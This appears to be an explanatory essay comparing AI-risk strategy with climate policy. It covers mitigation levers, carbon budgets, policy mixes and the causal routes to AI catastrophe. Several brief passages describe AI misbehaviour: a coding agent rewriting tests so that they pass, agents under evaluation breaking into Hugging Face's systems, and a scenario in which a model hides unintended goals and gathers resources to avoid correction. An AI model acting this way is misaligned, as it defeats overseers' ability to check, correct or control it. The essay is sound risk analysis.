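# Strategy for AI risk when no single measure would remove most of it

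## What a mitigation lever is, and why AI risk is compared with climate change

Artificial intelligence could cause harm on a very large scale in several ways. People could use it to build weapons, companies could lose control of systems they have trained, and states could go to war over it. A government or foundation that wants to lower these risks has limited money and attention, so it has to choose between concentrating on one measure and spreading its effort over many. This choice matters more when resources are scarce. The Ethics Centre, an Australian organisation, compares the response to climate change, which has a treaty, a scientific panel and hundreds of billions of dollars, with the "handful of underfunded" national institutes that work on keeping AI under human control.

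Most of the danger from climate change depends on one quantity, greenhouse gas emissions, so cutting emissions lowers the risk of drought, flooding and heat waves together. Researchers disagree about whether AI risk depends on any such quantity. Some think it depends mostly on the pace of AI development, so slowing or halting development would remove most of the risk. Others see several separate routes to disaster, each of which needs its own remedy.

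### Levers and instruments

A mitigation lever is a variable that people can change to lower a risk. Greenhouse gas emissions, for example, are a lever for the risk from warming. A lever is dominant if changing it could remove most of the risk, whatever else people did. An instrument is a policy or technology that moves a lever. Under a carbon tax, for instance, the government charges for each tonne of carbon dioxide, which makes coal power more expensive than wind power, so some utilities switch and emissions fall.

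The tax slows warming only by reducing emissions, so its value depends on both how far it moves that lever and how much the risk falls when the lever moves. A hypothetical example shows why a funder should consider these separately. Suppose moving one lever all the way would remove 80% of a risk, but the best law anyone can pass moves it only a tenth of the way. If risk falls in proportion, the law removes 8% of the total. Suppose moving a second lever all the way would remove the other 20%, and a cheap programme can move it halfway. The programme removes 10%, so the funder does better with the second lever, at least until someone finds a stronger way to move the first.

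Climate policy has followed a roughly similar pattern. Economists favoured carbon pricing, but it proved hard to enact, as Steve Newman recalled in *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* (Second Thoughts, spring 2023). Many trading schemes had loopholes that left them with little effect. Progress came from a mix of efficiency standards, subsidies, research grants and rebates. In 2026 a writer in the magazine Resources still listed carbon prices among the good policies that the US federal government had never adopted. Emissions remained the lever throughout. An instrument could fail without showing that the target was wrong, and people who agreed on the target still had to find out which instruments would work.

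Arguments about AI often confuse levers with instruments. If the pace of AI development is a lever, then a licensing law, a treaty and a cap on computer chips are instruments that might move it. A critic who doubts that China and the United States would ever sign such a treaty is objecting to an instrument. If the critic instead points out that criminals could go on misusing existing models, the objection is to the lever itself, and a better treaty would not resolve it.

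### Other terms

A pathway is a causal route from AI development to catastrophe. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents such routes as flowcharts. In one, capable AI is widely adopted, displaces people from paid work and leaves them unable to afford basic needs. A catastrophe is harm on a civilisational scale, such as a pandemic that kills a large part of humanity. Writers set the threshold in different places, so a stated probability of catastrophe is hard to interpret without knowing what its author counted as one.

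Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Anthropic's Mythos model is an example from 2026, and the writer in Resources warned that it could disrupt power grids and banking systems. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run such systems. A few countries hold most of it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly created, cites estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%.

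Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. If an engineer asks a coding agent to make a program pass its tests, an aligned agent repairs the program, while a misaligned one might rewrite the tests. Frontier companies still have no clear method for training models that reliably do what their developers intend, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), which quotes company leaders admitting this. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that the word can refer to the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. If it refers to users' intentions, a system that faithfully helps a terrorist is aligned.

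### The main kinds of danger

Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm. The risk depends on how much AI adds to what an attacker could already do. The evidence for this is fairly direct for cyberattacks. Bengio and colleagues describe a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and report that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in their operations. The evidence is thinner for biological weapons. Several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. It is hard to say how far the difficulty of obtaining materials would still stop a novice.

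Loss of control has competing definitions. Bengio and colleagues define it as a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The definition in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models requires only that humans have lost the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the European definition alongside an earlier version of the one from Bengio and colleagues. An incident that people end within days could meet the European definition but not the first.

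Events in 2026 made this difference matter in practice. In February, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose this risk. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the UN panel's conclusion that three conditions had come together in a real system, not just in a laboratory: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. People stopped the agents, so this was not loss of control as the February review defined it. The panel does not predict a severe case either, but it does not find the uncertainty reassuring. Yoshua Bengio chairs the February review and co-chairs the panel, so the two judgements are not wholly independent. *Handoff at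 Frontier AI Companies* describes how a worse case might arise: companies delegate more and more of their AI research to AI agents, some of the agents are misaligned, and the misaligned ones help build their successors.

Competition can cause conflict and racing even if nobody intends harm. Bengio and colleagues use "race to the bottom" for competition that drives rivals to gradually cut safety precautions to gain an advantage. A company that holds a model back for testing loses ground to any rival that does not wait. Between states, the same pressure could lead to war, since a government that expects a rival to win a lasting military advantage from AI has a reason to strike first. Attempts to stop the race also carry some risk of war. In a 2023 article in *Time*, which Second Thoughts quotes, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a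 nuclear exchange if that is what it takes to prevent large training runs. Apart from war, racing is harmful mainly because it leaves less time for precautions against misuse and loss of control.

Humans could lose influence gradually, without a takeover and perhaps without any single dramatic advance. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that incremental progress could erode people's hold over the systems society runs on, because existing incentives favour handing work and decisions to AI. An economy that no longer needs human labour is under less pressure to serve human needs. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios like this one for assuming, openly or tacitly, that technical progress continues without interruption. If progress were interrupted, institutions would have more time to respond, but the pressure to hand work to AI would remain.

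### Who compared AI with climate change, and what they wanted from it

The comparison with climate change is older than the current policy debate. Dahlgren's *Is AI safety the new climate change?* traces it to the first warnings about superintelligence from Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In 2023 people began to draw practical proposals from it, and most of the early ones concerned institutions.

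The model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments but does no research of its own. In June 2023, Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) recommended it as the inspiration for an international AI agency. A month later, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposed a Commission on Frontier AI to build scientific consensus about the risks. In October, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, called for an "IPCC for AI" in an article that Suleyman republished as *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (2023). They complained that lawmakers did not know what they were regulating. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wanted a similar body, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis*.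 He also drew a lesson from the world's delay on climate, saying it had taken too long to coordinate, in remarks quoted in Slashdot's *AI Risk Must Be Treated As Seriously As Climate Crisis*.

Within days, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) set out a fuller design. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was a co-author. The proposed panel would cover only safety and security, with independent funding and no power to make policy.

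Two objections came quickly. Spiked's *AI hysteria is out of control* (2023) argued that experts themselves made the most exaggerated claims, so a panel of experts would not be impartial. The second objection, which is harder to dismiss, is that companies lead AI development and control most of the information about its effects, whereas the IPCC can rely mostly on public and academic research. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, on the OECD's AI policy site, counts 51 notable models from industry in 2023 and 15 from universities.

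Governments created something close to the proposal anyway. The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, and the panel published a preliminary report in July 2026, with a comprehensive one due in 2027. Tony Oweke, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), lists how it differs from the climate model. The AI panel reports every year, whereas an IPCC cycle takes six or seven years, and governments do not approve its text. Four of its 40 members hold their main jobs at large US technology firms, so the worry about industry is only partly resolved. Even annual reports may be too slow, since the panel itself warns that the moment for a decision may have passed by the time good evidence exists.

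Other writers drew on climate change for advice on how to talk to the public. Newman wanted AI campaigners to plan for the long term, welcome people with different worries and offer hope. He argued for one broad movement on the grounds that AI's many harms all come through rising capability. A climate campaigner writing in 2026, in *Notes from the other existential risk*, said more about what had gone wrong. People had come to see the 1.5°C target as a cliff edge, although the science described many thresholds at different temperatures, and when 2024 became the first full year above it, the movement had to explain that it had not lost. Frightening messages often produced denial and helplessness. The campaigner also cites an Anthropic survey in which 64% of respondents named job loss as a worry and 27% named rogue AI, which came last.

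This advice fits harms that grow by degrees, such as fraud or unemployment, better than it fits loss of control. Newman conceded that there may be a threshold at which AI escapes human control, that nobody knows where it lies, and that delaying an apocalypse by a few years would not count for much as a partial success. He also assumed, in 2023, that the most serious risks were some way off. In 2026 the Resources article called AI "climate change on steroids" because some experts expected catastrophic risks within several years. It concluded that even a small chance of disaster justified immediate safeguards, the same argument the economist Martin Weitzman had made about warming in 2014.

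The lesson about adaptation probably transfers best. Climate policy distinguishes mitigation in the narrow sense, cutting net emissions, from adaptation, reducing the damage from the warming that still happens. (Sea walls are adaptation, but people's exposure to floods, which they reduce, is also a lever in the broad sense.) *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, applies the distinction to AI. Limits on what AI systems can do, or on who gets them, correspond to cutting emissions, and preparing society for capable AI corresponds to adaptation. The researchers expect the limits to become less feasible as more developers reach a given capability, and they cite an OECD estimate that adaptation receives 27% of climate finance. Climate campaigners were slow to accept adaptation, and it was underfunded in the meantime. Al Gore called faith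 in adaptation "a kind of laziness" in 1992 but had changed his mind by 2008, as *Notes from the other existential risk* recounts.

Law also has to adapt. Route Fifty's *AI is moving fast. Climate policy provides valuable lessons* (2025) argues that early rules on deepfakes failed because they were drafted too rigidly and, by the time they arrived, did not cover the ways people were using the technology.

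Even writers sympathetic to the comparison disagree about where it fails. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) holds that AI involves more diverse actors than climate change, moves faster and has more immediate competitive stakes. The climate campaigner sees fewer actors in AI, because billions of people emit carbon, while a handful of laboratories and perhaps a dozen or two states matter for frontier AI. The campaigner is closer to right about the frontier at present, since companies in two countries develop almost all the leading models. That may change, and the count does not include everyone who could misuse a model after its release. Restraint is also harder to argue for with AI, because people expect large benefits from it, including medical ones, that no one claimed for coal. Warming can also be measured objectively, which AI risk cannot.

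Anyone who sets strategy for AI risk therefore has three questions to answer before borrowing from climate policy. Does one lever matter far more than the others, as cutting emissions does for warming? Can people agree on what would count as solving AI risk, or is it what the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber in 1973 called a wicked problem, with no agreed formulation and no decisive test of a solution? And if no lever matters far more than the others, how should a government or funder decide what to do first and how much to spend on it?

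## Testing for a dominant lever: climate change and carbon dioxide

Climate change is the clearest example of a large risk with a dominant lever, carbon dioxide. Four conditions in particular make carbon dioxide a dominant lever. They are a way to compare AI with climate change, not an established test from the study of risk.

1. Most of the harm runs through one variable.
2. People can measure the variable.
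3. The harm responds to the variable predictably.
4. People can move the variable far enough to matter.

A variable can meet some of these requirements and fail others. The sun's brightness affects temperatures everywhere and satellites measure it precisely, but nobody can change it. Measurement is a more practical requirement than the rest, since carbon dioxide warmed the planet long before anyone measured it. But without measurements, a government cannot tell whether its policies have changed its emissions, and other governments cannot check its promises.

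### How much warming a tonne causes

Carbon dioxide does unusually well on predictability. Much of what people emit stays in the atmosphere for centuries, so warming depends on the total they have emitted since industrialisation and very little on when they emitted it. The IPCC reaffirmed in 2021 that the relation is close to a straight line. Its best estimate is that every 1,000 gigatonnes (Gt, or billion tonnes) of carbon dioxide raises the global temperature by 0.45°C:

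warming in °C ≈ 0.45 × emissions in Gt ÷ 1,000

The line is nearly straight because two effects roughly cancel. Each extra tonne traps slightly less heat than the one before, but the oceans also become slower to take up heat and carbon. The line's slope is less certain than its straightness. The IPCC's likely range is 0.27 to 0.63°C, so the same emissions could cause more than twice as much warming at the top of the range as at the bottom.

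*Fossil fuel CO2 emissions hit record high in 2025* (Global Carbon Project, 2025) projected that year's emissions at 38.1 Gt from fossil fuels and 4.1 Gt from changes in land use, such as deforestation. At 0.45°C per 1,000 Gt, the total of 42.2 Gt would cause about 0.02°C of warming. *Global Carbon Budget 2026* (Friedlingstein et al., 2026) raised the 2025 total to 42.8 Gt, which does not change the rounded result.

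A brief fall in emissions therefore barely affects the temperature. During the pandemic in 2020, fossil emissions fell by 5.7%, according to the *Global carbon budget* (2026) from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. By the formula, that drop of roughly 2 Gt avoided about a thousandth of a degree of warming, and the IPCC found no detectable response in the global climate. For the same reason, the temperature keeps rising even if emissions hold steady. Warming from carbon dioxide stops only when net emissions reach zero, which happens when people remove as much of the gas as they emit.

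### The carbon budget

The formula can also be used in reverse to calculate the remaining carbon budget, which is the amount of carbon dioxide that people can still emit before reaching a given temperature limit. For the 1.5°C limit, *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) gives a budget of 130 Gt from the start of 2026. Simply dividing the remaining warming by the coefficient gives more than twice that, which is too high. Human-induced warming reached 1.37°C in 2025, leaving 0.13°C, which works out to about 290 Gt, or nearly seven years of emissions.

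| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Temperature limit | 1.50°C |
| Subtract average human-induced warming in 2016–2025 | 1.24°C |
| Subtract future warming from other gases and particles | 0.10°C |
| Warming left for carbon dioxide | 0.16°C |
| Divide by 0.45°C per 1,000 Gt | about 360 Gt |
| Subtract emissions since the middle of 2016–2025 | 213 Gt |
| Subtract the effect of feedbacks such as thawing permafrost | 7 Gt |
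| Budget from the start of 2026 | about 130 Gt |

(The rounded inputs give nearer 140 Gt than 130, presumably because the published figure uses more decimal places.)

Most of the gap between 290 and 130 Gt comes from the 0.10°C set aside for other gases and particles. Some of that warming had already happened by 2025. The rest, about 0.07°C, lowers the simpler estimate by roughly 150 Gt. The calculation includes this further warming even though it assumes that methane emissions fall by half between 2020 and 2050, because it also assumes that sulphur dioxide falls by about 80%. Sulphur pollution forms aerosols, fine particles that reflect sunlight, so reducing it exposes warming that the particles had hidden.

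A budget of 130 Gt, which gives only a 50% chance of staying below 1.5°C, would last a little over three years at 42 Gt a year. The budget for an 83% chance was 30 Gt, and Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) projected that the world would use it up during 2026. CSIRO gives much larger budgets for higher limits: 510 Gt for 1.7°C and 1,035 Gt for 2°C, or 12 and 24 years of emissions at 2026 rates.

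These budgets are less exact than they look. In November 2026 the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) put the budget for 1.5°C at 150 Gt. If 130 Gt had remained in January, less than 100 Gt would have been left by November, so the two estimates differ by more than a year of emissions. Progress on the other gases could shift the budget even more, by around 200 Gt either way according to Forster and colleagues, which is more than the whole budget for 1.5°C. The straight line therefore predicts the effect of an extra tonne much better than it predicts how close the world is to a particular limit.

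The harm from warming is harder to predict than the warming itself. The IPCC cannot rule out abrupt changes such as a sharp increase in Antarctic melting, and it expects them to become more likely as temperatures rise. Some damage, once under way, also hardly responds to changes in carbon dioxide. Even if people removed enough of it to bring temperatures down, sea levels would take centuries to millennia to reverse course. So carbon dioxide meets the predictability condition in a limited sense. More of it reliably means more harm, but nobody can say precisely how much harm each tonne causes.

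### Measuring emissions and moving them

Friedlingstein and colleagues give the 2025 total as 42.8 Gt of carbon dioxide, plus or minus 3.2. Fossil emissions are easier to estimate because companies and governments keep records of the fuel they sell and burn. Land-use emissions are much harder to estimate, and the 2025 figure is 1.2 Gt of carbon, plus or minus 0.7 (a tonne of carbon makes about 3.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide). Researchers can check the total against direct measurements of how much accumulates in the air and estimates of how much land and sea absorb. They still revise the record. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) reports that the latest edition raised estimates of past fossil emissions by about 0.3 Gt a year, largely because new research found that cement reabsorbs less carbon dioxide than previously thought.

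A bigger discrepancy comes from definitions. The greenhouse gas emissions that national governments reported for 2023 added up to 45.7 Gt of carbon dioxide equivalent, while Forster and colleagues counted 56.3 Gt. Governments subtract the carbon that forests on managed land absorb, including through extra growth caused by rising carbon dioxide, but the scientists count that growth as natural. People therefore have to agree on what to count before they can use even a physical variable like this one in a treaty.

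The evidence that people can move emissions is more mixed. CSIRO counts 40 economies that cut fossil emissions significantly between 2016 and 2025 while growing, up from 22 in the previous decade. Those 40 economies produce 26% of the world's fossil emissions. *Global carbon emissions and decarbonization in 2025* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that clean electricity avoided 10.3 Gt of emissions in 2025, though that figure depends on assumptions about what people would have burned instead. Growth in total carbon dioxide emissions slowed from 1.7% a year in the earlier decade to 0.3% in the later one.

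The Global Carbon Project, however, expects total carbon dioxide emissions to reach a record 43.3 Gt in 2026. Fossil emissions will probably fall by 0.4%, partly because war closed the Strait of Hormuz and disrupted oil supplies, but rising land-use emissions will more than cancel the fall. New methods of removing carbon dioxide from the air, as opposed to planting trees, remove less than 30 minutes' worth of fossil emissions each year. Cutting emissions to zero is physically possible, and dozens of countries have started cutting theirs. The obstacles are mostly political and economic, which is one reason some scholars call climate change a "super wicked" problem.

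### Methane, reflected sunlight and adaptation

A dominant lever does not have to be the only one. By Forster and colleagues' figures, carbon dioxide made up about 76% of greenhouse gas emissions in 2024 and methane about 16%, with each gas weighted by its effect over 100 years. Methane breaks down in about a decade, so a tonne of it counts for nearly three times as much over 20 years, and its share is larger. Someone who cares mainly about the next few decades therefore has good reason to repair leaking gas pipes first. But cutting methane cannot stop warming from carbon dioxide, because carbon dioxide keeps accumulating. If a government delays cutting it, later generations are left with a permanently larger total, while delaying methane cuts loses some cooling temporarily.

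Reflecting sunlight comes closer to being a rival. The usual proposal is to spray sulphur compounds into the upper atmosphere to form reflective particles. The basic physics is well established. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 cooled the planet by roughly half a degree for a year or two, and air pollution also cools it unintentionally. Greenhouse gases alone would have warmed the world by more than 1.6°C by 2025, according to Forster and colleagues, but aerosols and other human influences held the rise to 1.37°C.

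Reflecting sunlight is a fast and probably cheap lever, but it hides warming without removing the cause. The particles fall out of the sky within a couple of years, so someone would have to keep replacing them for as long as carbon dioxide stayed high. If they stopped, the hidden warming would return quickly. The oceans would keep acidifying, and rainfall could shift in ways that are hard to forecast. Reflecting sunlight could reduce the damage while emissions fall, but relying on it alone would mean trusting governments to cooperate for centuries.

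Some adaptation is now unavoidable. The IPCC expects that by 2100, coastal floods that used to happen once a century will happen at least once a year at more than half of all tide gauges. Lower emissions help limit this flooding and also help crops inland, which a sea wall does not protect, so adaptation remains a secondary lever even where it is urgent.

### The case for "silver buckshot"

Gwyn Prins of the London School of Economics and Steve Rayner of Oxford were the best-known critics of climate policy built around emissions targets. In October 2007 they published a commentary in *Nature* called "Time to ditch Kyoto". The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 had committed rich countries to limits on their emissions. Prins and Rayner thought it had failed, that a successor on the same principles would fail too, and that Kyoto's supporters had discouraged people from looking for alternatives.

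Rayner and Prins (2007) set out those alternatives at greater length in *The Wrong Trousers*, an essay that offered seven principles. The first was to use "silver buckshot", meaning many measures at once, instead of a single silver bullet. They wanted to give up on universal agreements because fewer than 20 countries produced about 80% of emissions. They also argued that decisions should be made at the lowest level that could handle them, that carbon trading should grow from the bottom up, and that energy research and adaptation should get more money. Their last and most radical principle was that a successful climate policy need not be aimed at the climate.

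Within weeks, the economist John Quiggin, posting as John Q (2007), replied in *Prins and Rayner on Kyoto* that nobody knew what emissions would have been without the treaty. He thought a smaller meeting would not help, because the countries blocking a deal were the big emitters themselves. His main objection was that people who emit carbon dioxide do not pay for the damage, so they have no reason to stop until a policy gives them one. He argued that a carbon price would also lead companies to do much of the research that Prins and Rayner wanted from governments. He considered adaptation different, because people who adapt mostly get the benefit themselves and will do it anyway. When a reader asked why Bangladeshi peasants should have to pay for harm caused by rich emitters, Quiggin agreed that this was a problem but did not think it was Prins and Rayner's point.

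The physicist Hans Joachim Schellnhuber was more sympathetic. In *Kyoto* (2007), he accepted many of the criticisms of the treaty and added that its effect on the climate would have been negligible even if it had worked. But he doubted that local measures and research could bring in all the major emitters within the one or two decades he thought were left. He saw a global deal and action from below as complementary. Carbon Commentary's *Is Kyoto dead?* (2007) corrected some of Prins and Rayner's facts. They had reported a forecast that world energy demand would double by 2030, but the forecast was for a rise of just over 50%. The error made their case for energy research look more urgent than it was, but it has little bearing on whether Kyoto was working.

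After the Copenhagen climate summit of 2009 ended without a binding treaty, Prins brought together 14 authors for the Hartwell Paper, which said that the UN's 1992 climate framework had produced no discernible cuts in the real world, according to the announcement in Klimazwiebel's *new direction for climate policy* (2010). The paper went further than the 2007 essay by saying that a climate policy could not have emissions cuts as its "all encompassing goal", a line quoted in Hot Topic's critical response, *What becomes of the broken Hartwell?* It proposed pursuing aims that people already supported, such as access to energy, and letting emissions fall as a result. It still called for a carbon price, but a low one that rose slowly and paid for new technology, according to the summary in the Breakthrough Institute's *Hartwell Paper*.

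Much of this argument is about how to cut emissions. Someone who wants cheap solar power in place of a treaty still expects it to slow warming by cutting emissions. Even the claim that climate policy need not aim at the climate fits this reading, because cutting emissions has the same effect on the atmosphere whatever the motive. A family that buys an electric car because it is cheap to run cuts emissions, and so did the drivers who bought less fuel in 2026 because of a war.

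The critics have turned out to be largely right about instruments. Growth in solar power, wind power and electric cars now offsets about two-thirds of the emissions that rising energy demand would otherwise add. Subsidies and mandates helped to make that technology cheap, however, so its success does not show that governments could have ignored emissions. The political economist Elinor Ostrom also argued against waiting for a global treaty, without giving up on one. The Hartwell Paper makes a weaker case when it disputes the focus on carbon dioxide, because access to energy is a worthy goal, but burning coal to provide it warms the planet.

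### Many instruments on one lever

In *Stabilization Wedges* (2004), Stephen Pacala and Robert Socolow of Princeton showed how a long list of measures could serve a single target. They assumed that fossil emissions, then about 26 Gt of carbon dioxide a year, would double in 50 years if nothing changed. They divided the reduction needed to keep emissions flat into seven equal "wedges". Each wedge was a measure whose savings grew steadily from zero to 3.7 Gt a year, for a total of about 92 Gt over the 50 years. By the IPCC's coefficient, each wedge would avoid 0.04°C of warming.

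They listed 15 measures that could each supply a wedge with technology already in use, such as doubling the fuel economy of two billion cars or replacing coal plants with twice as much nuclear capacity as the world then had. No measure was big enough alone, but a planner could compare cars with reactors because both saved tonnes of the same gas. The common unit also makes double counting easy to spot. Halving the distance people drive would also supply a wedge, but doing that and doubling fuel economy would save three-quarters of the fuel, so the two together are worth one and a half wedges rather than two.

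Seven wedges would have slowed warming without stopping it, because flat emissions still add to the total. Emissions have not even stayed flat. Fossil emissions this year are projected to be 38.2 Gt, slightly above the 2026 level of about 37 Gt on a straight line from 26 Gt in 2004 to double that in 2054. Having enough technologies did not mean that governments would adopt policies to spread them.

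In *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions* (2024), Annika Stechemesser and colleagues tried to find out which policies work. They first used a statistical method to look for sudden large falls in emissions from a country's buildings, power stations, industry or transport, compared with what happened elsewhere. They then checked which of 1,500 policies, introduced by 41 countries between 1998 and 2022, had come in at around the same time. They found 63 successful cases, which together reduced emissions by between 0.6 and 1.8 Gt.

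The other policies may still have worked. The method detects only abrupt falls, so it would miss a research programme that made batteries cheaper over 20 years, and some of the 63 cases involved several policies. Still, even the upper figure for the total is only about 4% of one year's emissions.

Most types of policy had a larger effect in combination than alone. Bans and regulations tended to work when combined with a tax or another price incentive. Britain, for example, introduced a minimum carbon price for power stations alongside subsidies for renewables, tighter pollution rules and a plan to close coal plants. Taxes were the main exception, as they often worked about as well alone. Governments that adopt several measures at once may also be more determined to cut emissions, so the combination may not explain all of the larger effect. The findings support Prins and Rayner's view that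 one instrument is rarely enough, but they also support Quiggin's insistence on a price. A government would probably do better by choosing measures that reinforce each other than by combining policies at random.

A single lever can therefore require several policies. Britain's four measures worked in different ways, but all of them slowed warming by reducing carbon dioxide. Similarly, a long list of AI policies would not rule out a dominant lever if the policies all worked by changing the same thing.

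## Applying the test to AI: how many routes lead to catastrophe

The closest counterpart to carbon dioxide is probably AI capability, meaning the range and difficulty of the tasks that AI systems can do. Steve Newman made this comparison in Second Thoughts, arguing that targeted misinformation, job losses and a machine takeover would all come from rising capability, much as the harms of warming come from greenhouse gases. Capability also has several sources, including larger budgets, better training methods and specialised chips, just as emissions have many, such as transport, cement and rice farming.

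The rival view is that AI harms come from different people with different motives, in different institutions. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale AI risks, sorts them by whose actions cause the harm, whether those people act together and whether they cause it deliberately. These differences affect which policies can work. Police can arrest someone who uses a chatbot to plan an attack, but no one has committed a crime if thousands of firms each automate a few jobs and together leave a region without work.

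*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) presents a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) database of 1,725 descriptions of risks, taken from 74 earlier frameworks. The frameworks attribute 42% of the risks to AI systems and 38% to human decisions, with the rest mixed or unclear. Intended and unintended harms make up 35% each. Writers on AI evidently see no single cause, but these percentages are weak evidence about where the danger lies, because a risk that many frameworks mention is counted many times and the database does not record how likely or severe any risk is.

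Risks with different causes can also share a factor. Drunk drivers, worn brakes and icy roads cause crashes for unrelated reasons, but lower speeds make all of them less deadly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly describes the AI risk from each of four routes (misaligned autonomous systems, misuse, organisational failure and competition) as a mathematical function of several factors. Three factors appear in all four functions, but each function also has at least one of its own, such as an organisation's weaknesses or the pressure to deploy. The functions contain no numbers, so they can't be used to determine whether the shared factors matter more than the others.

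Capability also differs from carbon dioxide because its effect can depend on who uses it first. A tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming whether it comes from a hospital or a private jet. But a model that is good at finding flaws in software can cause great harm if criminals use it first, or prevent that harm if the software's owners do. All of these harms require capable AI, but the level of capability does not determine how large they will be.

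### Three routes, step by step

Suppose someone builds a biological weapon with AI help. A developer first trains a model with enough biological knowledge to be useful. An attacker gets access to it by using a public version, getting round its safeguards or stealing a copy, and uses it for expertise they lack. The attacker still has to obtain materials, make the weapon and release it, and health authorities have to fail to contain the outbreak.

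Loss of control also starts when developers train a highly capable model, but this one has goals they did not intend. Their tests miss the problem, and the company gives the model access to computers, money or its own research. The model uses that access to gain resources and avoid correction until people can no longer stop it. In one scenario in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, a superintelligent system then makes biological weapons and drones and causes human extinction. It could do this without aiming for extinction, as long as it was competent enough to carry out a plan that led there.

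Institutions could also erode gradually without any one system going badly wrong. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, illustrates this with a thought experiment, not a forecast, set in 2040. Personalised propaganda and faked videos have left people unable to agree on basic facts. Criminals have taken over household devices and use them to attack infrastructure. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and governments watch citizens who trust them less and less. Then a cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, distrust hampers attempts to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

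Some interventions would act on more than one of these routes:

| Intervention | Weapon built with AI help | Loss of control | Gradual erosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop training more capable models | Prevents help beyond what existing models can give | Prevents it, if people can control existing models | Slows it, but firms can still spread existing models |
| Test models before release | Can reveal dangerous knowledge | Can reveal unintended goals, unless the model hides them | Does little, because each product may be harmless alone |
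| Protect models from theft | Stops attackers from taking a copy | Makes it harder for a model to copy itself elsewhere | Does little |
| Strengthen power grids, computer security and public health | Limits the damage | Removes some means of attack | Removes some triggers |
| Protect workers and limit monopolies | Does little | Does little | Slows the loss of income and the concentration of power |

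The routes overlap most at the beginning and the end. All of them start with training, which supports Newman's argument. The blog Unfolding Atlas places misalignment at the training stage, misuse at deployment and systemic risk at the point where AI spreads through society, so a limit on training would take effect before all three. At the end, a vaccine could protect people from a pathogen whether a terrorist or a machine made it. The steps in between mostly need separate measures.

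An intervention can act on every route and still leave most of the risk. A stronger power grid would remove the trigger in Kasirzadeh's story, but a society that fragile might collapse after a banking crisis instead. Stopping new training would remove most of the risk only if most of it comes from models nobody has built yet.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh uses the 2040 story to distinguish two types of existential risk, meaning the risk that humanity dies out or declines so far that it can never recover. Decisive risk comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. Accumulative risk comes from many smaller disruptions that weaken society until a trigger causes permanent collapse.

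In the decisive case, a single system causes the damage, can reach almost everything and becomes steadily harder to stop. In the accumulative case, many systems cause local damage, which spreads along particular connections and grows as the problems make one another worse. Kasirzadeh therefore recommends central control of the most advanced AI, similar to nuclear non-proliferation rules, alongside a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share what they find. Financial regulators already watch in a similar way for problems that could spread through the financial system.

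Whether AI has a dominant lever depends heavily on which kind of risk is larger. If most of the risk is decisive, governments could remove most of it by stopping a handful of companies from building one kind of system. If most of it is accumulative, limits on frontier AI would achieve much less, because ordinary systems in wide use could do the damage.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more connected. COVID-19 began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a local crisis can spread quickly, but the world recovered, so it does not show that a collapse would be permanent. It is easier to defend a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which accumulated damage causes a catastrophe that people eventually recover from.

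Kasirzadeh also compares accumulative risk to the build-up of greenhouse gases, where each emission seems minor. Both build up gradually, but emissions can be added together in a common unit, and nobody has such a unit for lost jobs, hacked refrigerators and faked videos.

Competition between developers is another possible common cause. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes it as an amplifier, which makes misuse, misalignment and systemic harm more likely and more severe. Reducing competition might therefore help on every route, but it would not be enough alone, because a company with no rivals could still train a misaligned model. The paper also lists accidents, corporate indifference, failures to coordinate and the unpredictability of new capabilities as amplifiers.

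### Why capability tests do not measure danger

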